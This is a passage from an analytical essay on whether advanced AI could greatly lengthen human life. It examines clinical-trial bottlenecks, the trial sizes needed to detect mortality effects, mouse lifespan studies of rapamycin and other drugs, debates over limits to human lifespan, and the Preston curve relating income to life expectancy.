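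Other estimates are longer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* puts the time from phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020, including 1.3 years of regulatory review. In *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, nine companies took a median of 5.1 years from first financing to first human trial. Slides from ITIF (2024) put the whole path to market at 11 to 16 years.

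Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an Applied Clinical Trials article by an executive at the trials company IQVIA. If each of the three phases takes that long, enrolment accounts for about four of the ten years. The gaps between trials added 17 months in 2024, according to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025), and grew by three months in 2025. Companies use the gaps to decide whether to continue, find money and staff, and prepare the next trial. Subtracting enrolment, the gaps and 16 months for review leaves about three years in which researchers are only treating and following patients, the part that depends most on biology.

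AI can match patients to trials, choose hospitals and draft documents, so it could shorten enrolment and the gaps. Halving both would save about 2.9 years, but the halving is an illustrative assumption, not a measured effect. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster, doubts that such tools will achieve much without regulatory reform (*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, 2026).

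### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 5 years of discovery, 6 of trials and 1 of review. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls to 7.5 years (0.5 + 6 + 1), so the whole process is only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant discovery would leave 7 years. If discovery were ten times as fast and trials took half as long, the total would fall to 4.5 years.

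The number of new drugs each year depends on how many candidates companies start testing and what share of them succeed, not on how long each one takes. If companies start testing ten drugs a year and one in ten succeeds, they produce one new drug a year, whether each takes 12 years or 4.5.

| What AI changes | Years from idea to approval | New drugs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 1 |
| Discovery ten times as fast, same number of candidates | 7.5 | 1 |
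| The same, and trials take half as long | 4.5 | 1 |
| Discovery ten times as fast, and twice as many candidates succeed | 7.5 | 2 |
| Discovery ten times as fast, and ten times as many candidates | 7.5 | 10 |

Getting drugs sooner gives a one-time gain, while getting more new drugs each year gives a gain that keeps growing. Under the same generous assumption as before, that new drugs cause the whole fall in death rates, getting every drug 4.5 years sooner would make death rates about 7 percent lower than they would otherwise be. Doubling the number of new drugs each year would make them 37 percent lower after thirty years.

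Running more trials at once takes more patients. Sertkaya and colleagues' averages imply that a successful drug is tested on about 2,500 people in trials before approval, and that including failed candidates raises the number to about 6,300 per approved drug. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025, which would take about half a million participants at 6,300 per drug. Ten times as many drugs would take five million, and enrolment is already slow.

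Reducing failures would increase approvals less than one might expect from the approval rate. Even if AI could choose only drugs that would be approved, trials with the same total number of patients would produce only about two and a half times as many approvals, because most drugs that fail do so before the largest trials. The IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 drug launches a year over the next five years, about the same as now.

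Shorter trials can also lead to more new treatments by attracting investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent.

### Why trials that measure deaths are slow

A trial that tests whether a drug saves lives compares the number of deaths in two groups. Its precision depends almost entirely on how many people die, not on how many take part. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by a quarter, and 510 people die in two groups of equal size. About 291 of the deaths would be in the group without the drug and 219 in the group with it, a gap of 72. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 23 (the square root of 510), so the result is convincing. With only 50 deaths, the expected gap is about 7, which is no larger than chance typically produces.

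A standard formula gives the number of deaths a trial needs:

deaths needed ≈ 42 / (ln(1 − r))²

Here r is the proportional cut in the death rate, and the constant 42 is set to give a trial a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual level of statistical significance. A trial needs about 3,800 deaths to detect a 10 percent cut, 510 to detect a 25 percent cut, and 88 to detect a 50 percent cut. The table shows how many people a three-year trial would have to enrol to see that many deaths.

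| Participants | Yearly chance of dying without the drug | Drug cuts deaths by 10% | Drug cuts deaths by 25% | Drug cuts deaths by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 50 | 0.39% | 342,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Americans aged 75 to 84 | about 4% | 33,000 | 4,800 | 960 |
| Patients with a disease that kills a fifth of them each year | 20% | 8,100 | 1,200 | 230 |

Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of a phase 3 patient at about $53,000, so a trial of 50,000 people would cost about $2.7 billion. Phase 3 trials average 1,151 people for heart and circulatory drugs but 293 for cancer drugs, which is consistent with events coming faster in advanced cancer.

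Better drug design affects the formula only by increasing r. AI could identify people at higher risk, so that enough deaths would occur in a smaller trial, but the results might not apply to healthier people.

Osteoporosis shows how large, slow trials can discourage investment even when most of them succeed. Teslo describes a rat model of the disease that predicts human results so well that 83.7 percent of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. But fractures are rare, so these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Trials may therefore stay slow and expensive even if AI can predict which drugs will work. Cheap, effective osteoporosis drugs already exist, though, which leaves less money to be made from new ones, so the trials may not be the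 only reason so few are in development.

### Do very effective drugs avoid the wait?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so showing that it is worthwhile takes a huge study. Drugs that work very well get through trials faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months, for example, and he thinks two months would have been enough. With trials taking about a year per drug, many drugs in trials at once, and only a few rounds of trial and error, he thinks a transformation of medicine in five to ten years is realistic.

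The table supports part of this argument. Doubling a drug's effect from 25 to 50 percent cuts the trial size by about four fifths. If a treatment immediately halved the death rate of people aged 75 to 84, as in Jones's model, a trial of 10,000 people would show it in a little over three months.

Covid-19 also suited fast trials because the vaccines worked within weeks and the disease was spreading quickly. If 1 percent of unvaccinated people fall ill within two months, a trial of 40,000 people testing a vaccine that is 95 percent effective will see about 200 cases in the placebo group and 10 in the vaccine group. Chronic diseases take years or decades to develop, so a trial can't show that a drug prevents them until untreated participants have had time to fall ill.

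Halving the speed at which death rates rise with age is one of the largest effects anyone hopes for from a drug. An 80-year-old taking such a drug would have a death rate only about 4 percent lower after one year than without it, and about 20 percent lower after five. A trial of 10,000 people would take nearly six years to detect the benefit in 80-year-olds and more than ten years in 50-year-olds.

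Shorter trials also reveal less about safety. A three-month trial can't detect harm that appears after three years. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000, researchers must give the drug to about 30,000 people. Dying patients may accept that uncertainty, but healthy people taking a preventive drug have much more to lose.

American drug approvals suggest that promising drugs do go through human testing faster, but that the time saved is years less than Amodei hopes. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) covers 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Development in humans took a median of 7.2 years for drugs that used no expedited program, 5.2 years for drugs with "breakthrough" status and 4.9 years for drugs with accelerated approval, which often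 relies on early signs of benefit. The FDA didn't assign drugs to these programs at random, so the groups might have differed in other ways.

Almost half of the drugs that used a fast-track scheme were for cancer or blood diseases. Among drugs for heart disease, diabetes and high cholesterol, the eight that used a scheme took longer (7.5 years) than the 14 that didn't (5.4 years), although the difference could be due to chance. More than half of all approvals used at least one scheme, so the industry's ten-year figure already includes part of the possible saving. One of the quickest cases in *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* is the cancer drug adagrasib, which still took 2.9 years from its first trial to the application for approval.

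Amodei is more cautious about how quickly treatments will reach patients. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that trials would become much faster "but not infinitely fast". He noted that it took a year and a half to get the Covid-19 vaccine to everyone, and that campaigners are still trying to eradicate polio 50 years after the vaccine became available. He also worries that AI will discover drugs faster than regulators can process them.

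### What regulators have changed

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on using AI to support claims about a drug's safety or effectiveness. Companies would be expected to show that a model is reliable for its purpose, with stronger evidence where a mistake could do more harm. The guidance makes AI evidence easier to submit but doesn't replace trials. Japan's drug regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer and plans to use AI in its own work, according to IQVIA (2026).

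In April 2025 the FDA also announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs, using computer models and tests on human cells instead. Animal tests are part of the 31 months before human trials begin, so replacing them could save some of that time but wouldn't shorten the trials. The trials could become riskier if the new tests miss dangers that animal tests would have revealed.

Regulators are also becoming more open to adaptive trials, which researchers can adjust as results arrive, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Researchers can drop an ineffective dose early or stop the trial once the benefit is clear, but they still have to wait for patients' outcomes.

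Surrogate measures could save more time. A surrogate is an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about, as bone density does for fractures. Teslo reports that the FDA relied on short-term surrogates for about 92 percent of its approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment. AI could help find new surrogates by comparing data across trials. However, Teslo writes that scattered data, little funding and a slow, opaque approval process hindered a 12-year effort to establish bone density as a surrogate. There is no accepted surrogate for ageing.

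Teslo's other proposal would speed up small early trials, which matter for AI because they produce the human data that better models need. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most of these trials and researchers only have to notify the regulator. American companies must also apply to the FDA. In informal interviews, people in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. The time saved would come before any patient receives the drug.

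Even an instant regulatory decision would save only about 16 of the roughly 120 months from phase 1 to approval. The FDA's priority review aims to take six months instead of ten. Regulators affect the timeline more through the evidence they require, which determines how many patients a company must enrol and how long it must follow them.

The available figures show no overall time saving from AI. IQVIA's measure of the time from phase 1 to approval was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials. (An earlier IQVIA edition put the 2024 figure at 9.3.) IQVIA attributes the increase to longer trials, slow enrolment and longer gaps between trials, despite investment in AI. Part of the increase came from a larger share of cancer trials, although enrolment in those trials became faster. A drug approved in 2025 typically began its trials around 2015, so the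 measure responds slowly to recent changes. Enrolment times are more up to date, and they got longer.

### What the wait does to the models

Bostrom writes that "substantial mortality reductions seem unlikely to materialize quickly" from AI systems somewhat short of superintelligence, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach people around the world. But his main model assumes the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence launches. A superintelligence might design treatments so reliable that they need little testing, or people might choose to take them untested, but otherwise the same delay would apply.

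If the fall in the death rate came ten years after launch, Bostrom's cutoff without discounting would drop only from 97 to 96 percent, because ten years is short compared with 1,400 years of life. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, it would drop from 44 to 31 percent. In Jones's model, with risk aversion of 2 and fast growth, a ten-year delay before the death rate halves would lower the cutoff from 29 to about 26 percent. This drop is smaller than in Bostrom's discounted case because Jones's planner also counts the benefit to everyone born later.

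## Can ageing itself be slowed?

Several drugs make laboratory mice live longer, in the best cases by about a third, but nobody has shown that any treatment slows ageing in people. The largest lifespan gains assumed from advanced AI depend on slowing human ageing, because curing diseases one by one would add too few years. Amodei's average lifespan of 150 would require people to age at about half the present rate. Bostrom's 1,400 years would require ageing to stop, and to reverse in people who are already old.

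### What ageing is

Chmielewski and Strzelec (2026), in *The Hallmarks of Aging*, describe ageing as a gradual decline in the body's structure, function and ability to recover, which makes disease and death more likely. Biologists divide it into "hallmarks", processes that worsen with age and that speed up or slow down ageing when researchers interfere with them. A team led by Carlos López-Otín listed nine in 2013 and twelve in 2023. *Targeting the hallmarks of aging* groups such processes into three layers:

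- **Damage:** mutations in DNA, shortening of telomeres (the caps that protect the ends of chromosomes), changes to the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses, build-up of misfolded proteins, and failure of the system that recycles a cell's worn-out parts.
- **Responses that become harmful:** faulty sensing of nutrients, failing mitochondria (which supply the cell's energy), and senescent cells, which stop dividing but don't die.
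- **Failures of whole tissues:** exhausted stem cells, disrupted signals between cells, chronic inflammation, and changes in gut microbes.

In 2025 the list of hallmarks of ageing grew to fourteen with the addition of social isolation and changes in the material between cells, according to *What Are the Key Elements for Achieving Well-Being*. Chmielewski and Strzelec still count twelve.

Failure in one process sets off others. A cell whose telomeres get too short may become senescent and release inflammatory signals, which can make neighbouring cells senescent and interfere with stem cells. Evolution also helps explain why so many systems decline over the same decades. Few of our ancestors reached old age, so natural selection did little to keep any system working much longer than the rest.

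Because these processes are connected, fixing one might ease several others, but the remaining ones could still kill, just as people saved from cancer can still die of heart disease. Chmielewski and Strzelec conclude that scientists don't yet know which processes come first in humans, or whether fixing any one of them would be enough.

Some ageing processes also protect us. Senescence and short telomeres stop damaged cells from growing into tumours, so a treatment that lengthens telomeres could help cancers grow. Inflammation fights infection. In the CANTOS trial, a drug that blocked one inflammatory signal reduced further heart and circulatory problems in some heart patients but increased deaths from infection.

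### Longer-lived mice

The best animal evidence comes from the Interventions Testing Program, run by the US National Institute on Aging. It tests each substance at three laboratories simultaneously, using genetically mixed mice so that the results don't depend on the peculiarities of one inbred strain. *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril* (Strong, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports that eight of the 35 substances tested had lengthened life in at least one sex, five of them only in males.

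Rapamycin has the strongest record. Doctors use it to suppress the immune system after organ transplants, and it blocks mTOR, a protein that makes cells grow when nutrients are plentiful. *Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026) lists mouse studies by the programme and at least twelve other groups. The table shows the eight results for mice that ate a high dose continuously. The last column is the untreated lifespan multiplied by the gain.

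| Age when treatment began | Sex | Median lifespan, untreated (days) | Gain | Median lifespan, treated (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Male | 509 | 43% | 728 |
| 3 months | Female | 711 | 23% | 875 |
| 6 months | Male | 718 | 29% | 923 |
| 6 months | Female | 837 | 25% | 1,046 |
| 9 months | Male | 807 | 23% | 993 |
| 9 months | Female | 896 | 26% | 1,129 |
| 20 months | Male | 772 | 11% | 857 |
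| 20 months | Female | 905 | 15% | 1,041 |

The 43 percent gain is the least impressive result in the table, because the treated males in that group died younger than the untreated mice in five of the other seven groups. When something in a colony kills mice early, a drug that counteracts it can look like a treatment for ageing. The other groups that started treatment by 9 months gained between 23 and 29 percent. Mice that started at 20 months, roughly equivalent to 60 in a person, gained about half as much. The smaller gain from starting late matters for Bostrom's model because many of the people in it are already middle-aged or old.

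Short-lived controls also inflated one of the programme's best results. Strong and colleagues gave mice rapamycin and acarbose, a diabetes drug, from 9 months of age, and median lifespan rose by 28 percent in females and 37 percent in males. But the male gain was 13 percent at one laboratory, 25 percent at another and 50 percent at the third, in Texas, where untreated males lived only 676 days. Based on the programme's past records, untreated males there should have lifespans that short in only about one test in 90. The researchers suspect that something unknown in the environment harmed the untreated mice more than the treated ones.

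In *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan* (2025), Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues gave about 100 to 120 mice of each sex rapamycin and trametinib, a melanoma drug. Median lifespan rose by 35 percent in females and 27 percent in males. The reported hazard ratios imply that the combination cut death rates by about 85 percent in females and 73 percent in males, which is more than Jones assumes. By the Gompertz formula, the same cuts in human death rates would add about 21 and 15 years of life, respectively.

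The drugs may work partly by delaying cancer, since doctors use trametinib to treat it and rapamycin also acts against it. At 24 months, about half of untreated females and 70 percent of untreated males had liver tumours. If the gain in lifespan came mainly from fewer tumours, it would carry over poorly to people, because curing cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy. But rapamycin alone lengthened life without significantly reducing liver tumours, and the combination also reduced inflammation in the brain, kidneys and muscles. Delayed cancer therefore probably explains only part of the gain.

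### Checking the 25 to 50 percent claim

Amodei says that existing drugs increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent "with limited ill effects". In mice, the increases reach only the lower part of that range, and only when two drugs are combined. Gkioni and colleagues found that maximum lifespan rose by 17 to 18 percent with rapamycin alone and by 26 to 32 percent with rapamycin and a second drug. With rapamycin and acarbose, the age that a tenth of the mice outlived rose by 21 to 24 percent.

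The evidence for rats is weaker. Strong and colleagues mention a report that an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug, lengthens life in rats. When they tested another ACE inhibitor, captopril, it extended the median lifespan of female mice by only 4 or 5 percent. Rapamycin's side effects also aren't trivial. It raised blood sugar in old mice, and in people it can also raise blood fats and weaken the immune system.

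Eating less works at least as well as any single drug. *Dietary restriction impacts health and lifespan of genetically diverse mice* (Di Francesco et al., 2024) reports a study of 960 female mice. Those that ate freely lived 25 months on average, while those given 60 percent of the usual food lived 34 months, 36 percent longer.

Partial reprogramming, a more ambitious approach, briefly switches on genes that are active in embryos to restore youthful patterns of gene activity without turning a cell back into a stem cell. Chmielewski and Strzelec describe an experiment in which researchers used a virus to deliver three such genes throughout the bodies of 124-week-old mice. The treated mice were less frail and had a longer median remaining lifespan. But mice that old have so little time left that doubling it from, say, 10 weeks to 20 would make their whole lives only 7 percent longer. The experiment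 included only males, and reprogramming can cause tumours or make cells lose their specialised functions.

### What happens in longer-lived animals

Gains tend to shrink in species that already live long. Altering a single gene can double the lifespan of the laboratory worm *C. elegans*, but no treatment has come close to doubling the lifespan of a normal mouse. Drugs don't always follow this pattern. *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species* describes two worm experiments with rapamycin, where one lengthened life by only 9 percent and the other raised maximum lifespan by 29 percent, similar to the gains in mice.

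Two long American studies of rhesus monkeys tested caloric restriction, eating less without becoming malnourished. Monkeys that ate about 30 percent less lived longer than the others at the University of Wisconsin, but not at the National Institute on Aging. The two teams compared their data in *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys* (Mattison and colleagues, 2017) and concluded that eating less improves both. They attributed the disagreement largely to differences in diet, feeding and the age at which restriction began. The Wisconsin comparison monkeys ate freely from a sugary diet, while those at the institute ate measured portions of healthier food, so restriction had less room to help at the institute. Studies of short-lived mice have a similar problem.

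Rapamycin may extend life in monkeys too. Lamming reports preliminary results from a study of 66 middle-aged marmosets, in which treated animals lived 15 percent longer. The researchers haven't published the full study. A trial of rapamycin in large pet dogs had enrolled 158 animals by 2025 and will follow them for three years, but it has no results yet.

The shrinkage plausibly reflects how mice and humans evolved. Wild mice usually die young, so evolution favours fast breeding over careful repair. When food is scarce, though, a mouse can gain by delaying reproduction and maintaining its body until food returns. Switching into that mode adds a large fraction to its short life. Humans evolved to live for decades, so our bodies probably already do much of the extra maintenance that these drugs trigger in mice.

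Even a smaller effect in humans than in mice would matter for Jones's model. If a drug lengthened human lives by 12 percent, about half the usual gain in mice that started rapamycin young, life expectancy would rise from 80 to about 90. That is a larger gain than halving every death rate would produce, but life expectancy would still be 60 years below Amodei's figure.

### Trials in people

No trial has shown that a drug slows ageing in people or extends their lives by doing so. This is partly because the American and European drug agencies don't classify ageing as a disease, so researchers mostly test treatments against particular illnesses, as *Towards Precision Geromedicine in Singapore* explains.

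**Rapamycin and similar drugs.** Chmielewski and Strzelec describe a mid-stage trial in which a low dose of an mTOR-blocking drug reduced respiratory infections, but a larger phase 3 trial found no reduction in symptomatic respiratory illness. Small studies have found better responses to vaccines and improved heart function in older men. In a study of people with mild memory problems, 1 mg of rapamycin a day didn't change signs of Alzheimer's disease, probably because too little of the drug reached the fluid around the brain, according to Lamming. Some people already take rapamycin in the hope of living longer, but without a comparison group their experience shows little about whether it works.

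Researchers are testing whether metformin, a common diabetes drug, can delay several diseases of old age at once. Chmielewski and Strzelec find no evidence that it slows ageing in people. The mouse evidence is also poor. *Sex differences in pharmacological interventions and their effects on lifespan and healthspan* lists one experiment in which metformin did not change the lifespan of males on a fatty diet and another in which it shortened the lives of old females.

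**Senolytics** are drugs that kill senescent cells. The best-studied treatment combines dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, with the plant compound quercetin. In small trials in lung scarring and diabetic kidney disease, patients tolerated it and there were some hints of benefit. In a randomised trial in postmenopausal women, it didn't reduce bone breakdown, the trial's main measure. Women with more senescent cells seemed to respond better, but this came from an exploratory analysis, so another trial would have to confirm it.

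No clinical study has established that reprogramming cells throughout the body is safe or effective in people. It carries a risk of cancer, which is especially hard to accept in a treatment for healthy people.

These results are disappointing, but they come from a few small or short trials, mostly of drugs developed for other purposes, so they are weak evidence about what a purpose-built treatment could do. They do show that a strong result in mice doesn't reliably predict even a modest one in people.

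### Can a blood test replace the wait?

A measure of "biological age" could shorten trials by removing the need to wait for deaths. The best-known measures are epigenetic clocks, which use chemical tags on DNA to estimate a person's age, risk of dying or state of health. Clocks can predict death and disability across large groups, but *Drugs and Healthy Aging* makes clear that it is an assumption that they measure ageing itself.

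Designers trained some clocks to match people's ages and others to predict death, so different clocks measure different things. Readings also change after pregnancy, surgery, infection or exercise. If a reading can shift during a week of illness and return on recovery, a lower reading after taking a drug doesn't prove that the person is lastingly younger. A drug might change the tags a clock reads without changing the rest of the body. As Amodei recognises, the biomarkers he hopes for would have to stay reliable even when researchers are trying to improve the readings.

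To show that an ageing clock is reliable, researchers need evidence that treatments which improve its reading also lengthen life. No drug has yet slowed human ageing, so they have no successful treatment to test the clocks against. They could partly avoid this problem by testing clocks on stored blood from past trials of drugs that did reduce deaths, such as blood pressure drugs. A clock that passed would be more credible, but it might still miss the effects of a treatment that works in an entirely different way. AI could help build better clocks from larger datasets, but it would still need data on how long people lived.

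### Is there a fixed limit?

Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122, still holds the record for the longest human life. In *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (2016), Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued that her record marks a natural limit. They found that the age of the oldest person to die each year rose until the early 1990s and then levelled off at around 115. They put the chance of anyone living past 125 in a given year at less than one in 10,000. Critics replied that the trend rested on very few deaths and that the researchers had chosen where to split the data after looking at it.

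Barbi and colleagues reported in *The plateau of human mortality* (2018) that death rates stop rising after age 105. They followed almost 4,000 Italians who had reached that age and checked their birth records. About half died each year, whether they were 105 or 110. If that is right, there is no age at which death becomes certain.

The main objection is that some recorded ages may be wrong. If a few 90-year-olds are recorded as 105, they survive better than real 105-year-olds and make up a growing share of the group at each later age. This can create a false plateau in death rates. The Italian researchers' checks reduce the problem, but their data included very few people over 110.

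Whoever is right, anyone who ages normally faces a practical limit on lifespan. If people had a 50 percent chance of dying each year from age 105, only about one in 130,000 of those who reached 105 would reach 122. Doubling the number of 105-year-olds would raise the expected record by only one year. *Extending maximal human lifespan*, a chapter on the Weizmann Institute's website, notes that the age of the oldest living person has risen by about a year per decade since 1960. That rise could happen without any change in how people age if the number of very old people doubled every decade.

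The dispute is therefore about how long people can live if nobody changes the ageing process, and it doesn't show whether medicine could change that process. But if the plateau is real, humans reach a constant death rate of about 50 percent a year, roughly 700 times Bostrom's constant rate.

### What a death rate that never rises would take

Even drastically slowing ageing would not produce Bostrom's life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If everyone started with the 0.07 percent annual death rate of a 20-year-old and then aged at a tenth of the present speed, they could expect about 250 more years by the Gompertz formula. At a hundredth of the present speed, they could expect about 780. To reach 1,400, medicine would have to repair damage as fast as it accumulates, indefinitely.

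The repair would also have to be almost complete. If a treatment removed 99 percent of the age-related risk of dying but left the other 1 percent to rise as usual, the remaining risk would double every 7.7 years and reach today's level after 51 years, so the average person would live to about 131. Some kinds of damage are especially hard to repair. Chmielewski and Strzelec point out that many proteins between cells last a long time and collect damage that replacing the cells doesn't correct. Bostrom imagines curing Alzheimer's disease by regrowing lost brain cells, but new cells wouldn't necessarily restore the memories that the old ones held.

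Long-lived animals show that biology permits much longer lives than ours. Besides the turtles Amodei mentions, bowhead whales, which are mammals, probably live for about 200 years. The most relevant animal may be the naked mole-rat, a rodent the size of a mouse. Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein (2018), in *Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws by not increasing with age*, found that captive adults of any age had about a one in 10,000 chance of dying each day. Other researchers doubt that the risk stays constant with age, because few of the animals in the data were very old. Even if it does, the rate is about 3.6 percent a year, some 50 times Bostrom's figure.

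These species also have bodies that evolved to last, with differences that act from the embryo onwards. Scientists could copy some of their genes, but that might do little for a 70-year-old whose arteries and brain have already aged. The animals are good evidence that no law of nature fixes human lifespan at its present length, but much weaker evidence that people alive today could live for centuries.

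The best argument that a superintelligence could succeed is that every baby grows from the cells of adults who have aged, yet begins life young. Living cells must therefore have ways to discard or repair the effects of age, and reprogramming suggests that scientists can trigger some of them deliberately. The mouse experiments add some support, because drugs that act on different processes can have additive effects. A superintelligence could study all the hallmarks at once and design a treatment for each. Its first treatments wouldn't need to be complete if they brought people to escape velocity.

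But a baby grows a new body, whereas rejuvenation would have to renew an existing brain without erasing the person. Nobody knows what goes wrong in a human body at 150 either, because nobody has lived that long. New kinds of damage could appear, and a superintelligence might have to wait decades to see them. Rejuvenation could still be possible, since doctors could treat new problems as they arose.

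Even a small chance of success can affect Bostrom's conclusions. Suppose superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 more years of life and otherwise gives them 60, compared with 40 at present. The average is 194 years, and his simple rule gives a cutoff of 79 percent. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the cutoff falls to about 19 percent, only slightly above the 15 percent that would apply if people were certain to get 60 years. How much the biology of ageing matters to the conclusion therefore depends on how much weight people give to years that are centuries away.

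## How much could come from higher incomes instead of new medicine?

Ten years of 10 percent growth might add a year or two to life expectancy in a rich country, and two or three in a poor one, even if medicine did not improve. People live longer in richer countries, and richer people live longer within each country, so AI could lower death rates just by raising incomes. But much of the gap in lifespan between rich and poor has causes other than money, and extra income adds fewer years the richer people already are.

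Jones sets growth and mortality separately in his model, so his cases with an unchanged death rate leave out the effect of income on health. In his other cases, the halved death rate may already include this effect, because he expects people to value longer lives more as they get richer. Adding a health benefit from wealth on top of the halving could count the same years of life twice.

### The Preston curve

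In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared life expectancy and income per person across countries in the 1900s, 1930s and 1960s. In each period life expectancy rose steeply with income among poor countries and levelled off among rich ones, a pattern now called the Preston curve. The curve also moved upwards, so people in countries with the same average income lived longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s.

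*Global Disparities in Premature Mortality* (Karlsson, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) fits similar curves for 169 countries, using the chance of dying before 70. Its 2019 curve predicts a 36 percent chance at India's income of about $7,300 per person and 27 percent at China's $17,000, so a doubling of income goes with a fall of about 7 percentage points. Countries can be far from the curve. China's actual figure was 21 percent, slightly lower than the 22 percent in the much richer United States, where mortality was what the 1976 curve would predict for its income.

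The flattening is easier to see in years of life. *The role of alcohol control policy on the level of alcohol consumption*, a study of Southeast Asia from 2000 to 2022, found that an extra $1,000 of income per person was associated with 2.8 more years of life expectancy while countries were in the low-income group, 0.5 years in the lower-middle group and only 0.05 in the high-income group.

Prados de la Escosura (2022), in *Health, income, and the Preston curve*, finds instead that health improves faster as countries get richer. But his health index gives more credit for gains at high life expectancies, because he considers them harder to achieve. Going from 75 to 80 years raises the index about 4.5 times as much as going from 50 to 55, so his result could hold even if each extra dollar adds fewer years of life than the last. The index also treats 85 as the maximum life expectancy, so it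 can't help assess a claim about a life expectancy of 150.

### Moving along the curve or shifting it

Life expectancy can rise because a country gets richer, as it would with faster growth alone, which moves the country along the curve relating life expectancy to income. New knowledge can also raise life expectancy at every level of income, which shifts the curve, as Amodei's century of medical progress in a decade would.

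Prados de la Escosura estimated how much income and medical knowledge each contributed to better health. To estimate the contribution of income between 1870 and 1913, for example, he put 1913 incomes into the 1870 curve relating income to health. This shows how much health would have improved if people had become richer but medical knowledge had stayed the same. He then repeated the calculation with the 1913 curve and averaged the two results. He attributed the rest of the improvement to medical knowledge.

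| Period | Share of the improvement due to income | Share due to medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| 1913–1950 | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| 1950–1970 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 1970–2015 | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| 1870–2015 | 50.2% | 49.8% |

The split is even over the whole period but varies widely within it, and the figure for 1950 to 1970 is hard to believe, because antibiotics and vaccines were spreading around the world in those years. The mix of countries probably distorted that figure. Prados de la Escosura notes that the countries with fairly high incomes in 1950 were mostly in Western Europe and had better education and more political freedom than those that had reached the same incomes by 1970. This makes the 1950 curve look unusually good and hides some of the progress that followed. The medical share is also just whatever income doesn't explain, so it includes the effects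 of schooling, government policy and anything else that changed.

The link between a country's income growth and its health gains can be loose. Between 1960 and 1990, South Korea's income per person roughly quintupled and its infant mortality fell by 80 percent. Infant mortality fell by 74 percent in Jamaica, where income grew by only 39 percent, but by only half in Brazil, where income almost tripled.

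Whether a medical advance reaches poor countries depends partly on its cost. Karlsson and colleagues point to vaccines, rehydration salts and blood pressure drugs, which save many lives cheaply and let countries achieve good health at lower incomes. Prados de la Escosura notes that newer treatments for heart and lung disease in old age cost more and have mostly helped rich countries. AI discoveries that resembled vaccines would improve health at every income level, but people would need higher incomes to benefit from discoveries that resembled heart surgery.

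### Does the money itself save lives?

The slope of the Preston curve overstates how much extra income would lengthen lives. Good government or widespread schooling can make a country both richer and healthier, and healthy people also earn more. Both effects would link income to lifespan even if income had no effect on health.

In *Wealthier is Healthier*, Pritchett and Summers (1996) tried to isolate the effect of income on infant mortality in 58 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. Across countries, 10 percent more income went with about 7 percent lower infant mortality. They then compared each country with itself five years earlier, which removes the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as climate. This cut the apparent effect by about two thirds, to 2.4 percent, and accounting for schooling reduced it to 1.9 percent.

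To check that income was the cause, they looked for factors that change a country's income but have no other obvious effect on babies' health, such as the world prices of its exports relative to its imports and the share of GDP it invests. The estimates based on these factors were all at least as large as the simple one, which suggests that the link didn't arise merely because healthier babies raised incomes or because something else improved both. But the estimates were imprecise, and the one based on world prices was consistent with no effect. The researchers also rejected one of their four measures, the black-market premium on foreign currency, because it rises during social unrest, which can harm babies directly.

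They concluded that 10 percent more income lowers infant and child mortality by 2 to 4 percent in the long run. The effect on life expectancy was much smaller, about one extra month for the same increase in income, and could have been due to chance. Adults in poor countries die less often than children from infections that food and clean water prevent. Some adult risks, including car accidents, smoking and drinking, grow with income.

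Jetter, Laudage and Stadelmann (2016), in *The Intimate Link between Income Levels and Life Expectancy*, used data on 197 countries from 1800 to 2012 and called economic growth the "predominant medicine" for longer lives. Income alone explained 64 percent of the variation in life expectancy. But their fullest model also accounts for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes, and each country's long-term trend. In that model, going from no income to about $15,500 per person, where the curve flattens, adds only 2.9 years.

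That figure is probably too low. If a country's income and life expectancy both rise steadily for a century, the model includes both increases in the country's trend and counts none of the gain in life expectancy as an effect of income. Estimates based on short periods also tend to be too low, because clean water and better schools take time to affect health. When Pritchett and Summers lengthened the interval between observations from five years to thirty, the estimated effect of income on infant mortality almost tripled.

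### Rich and poor in rich countries

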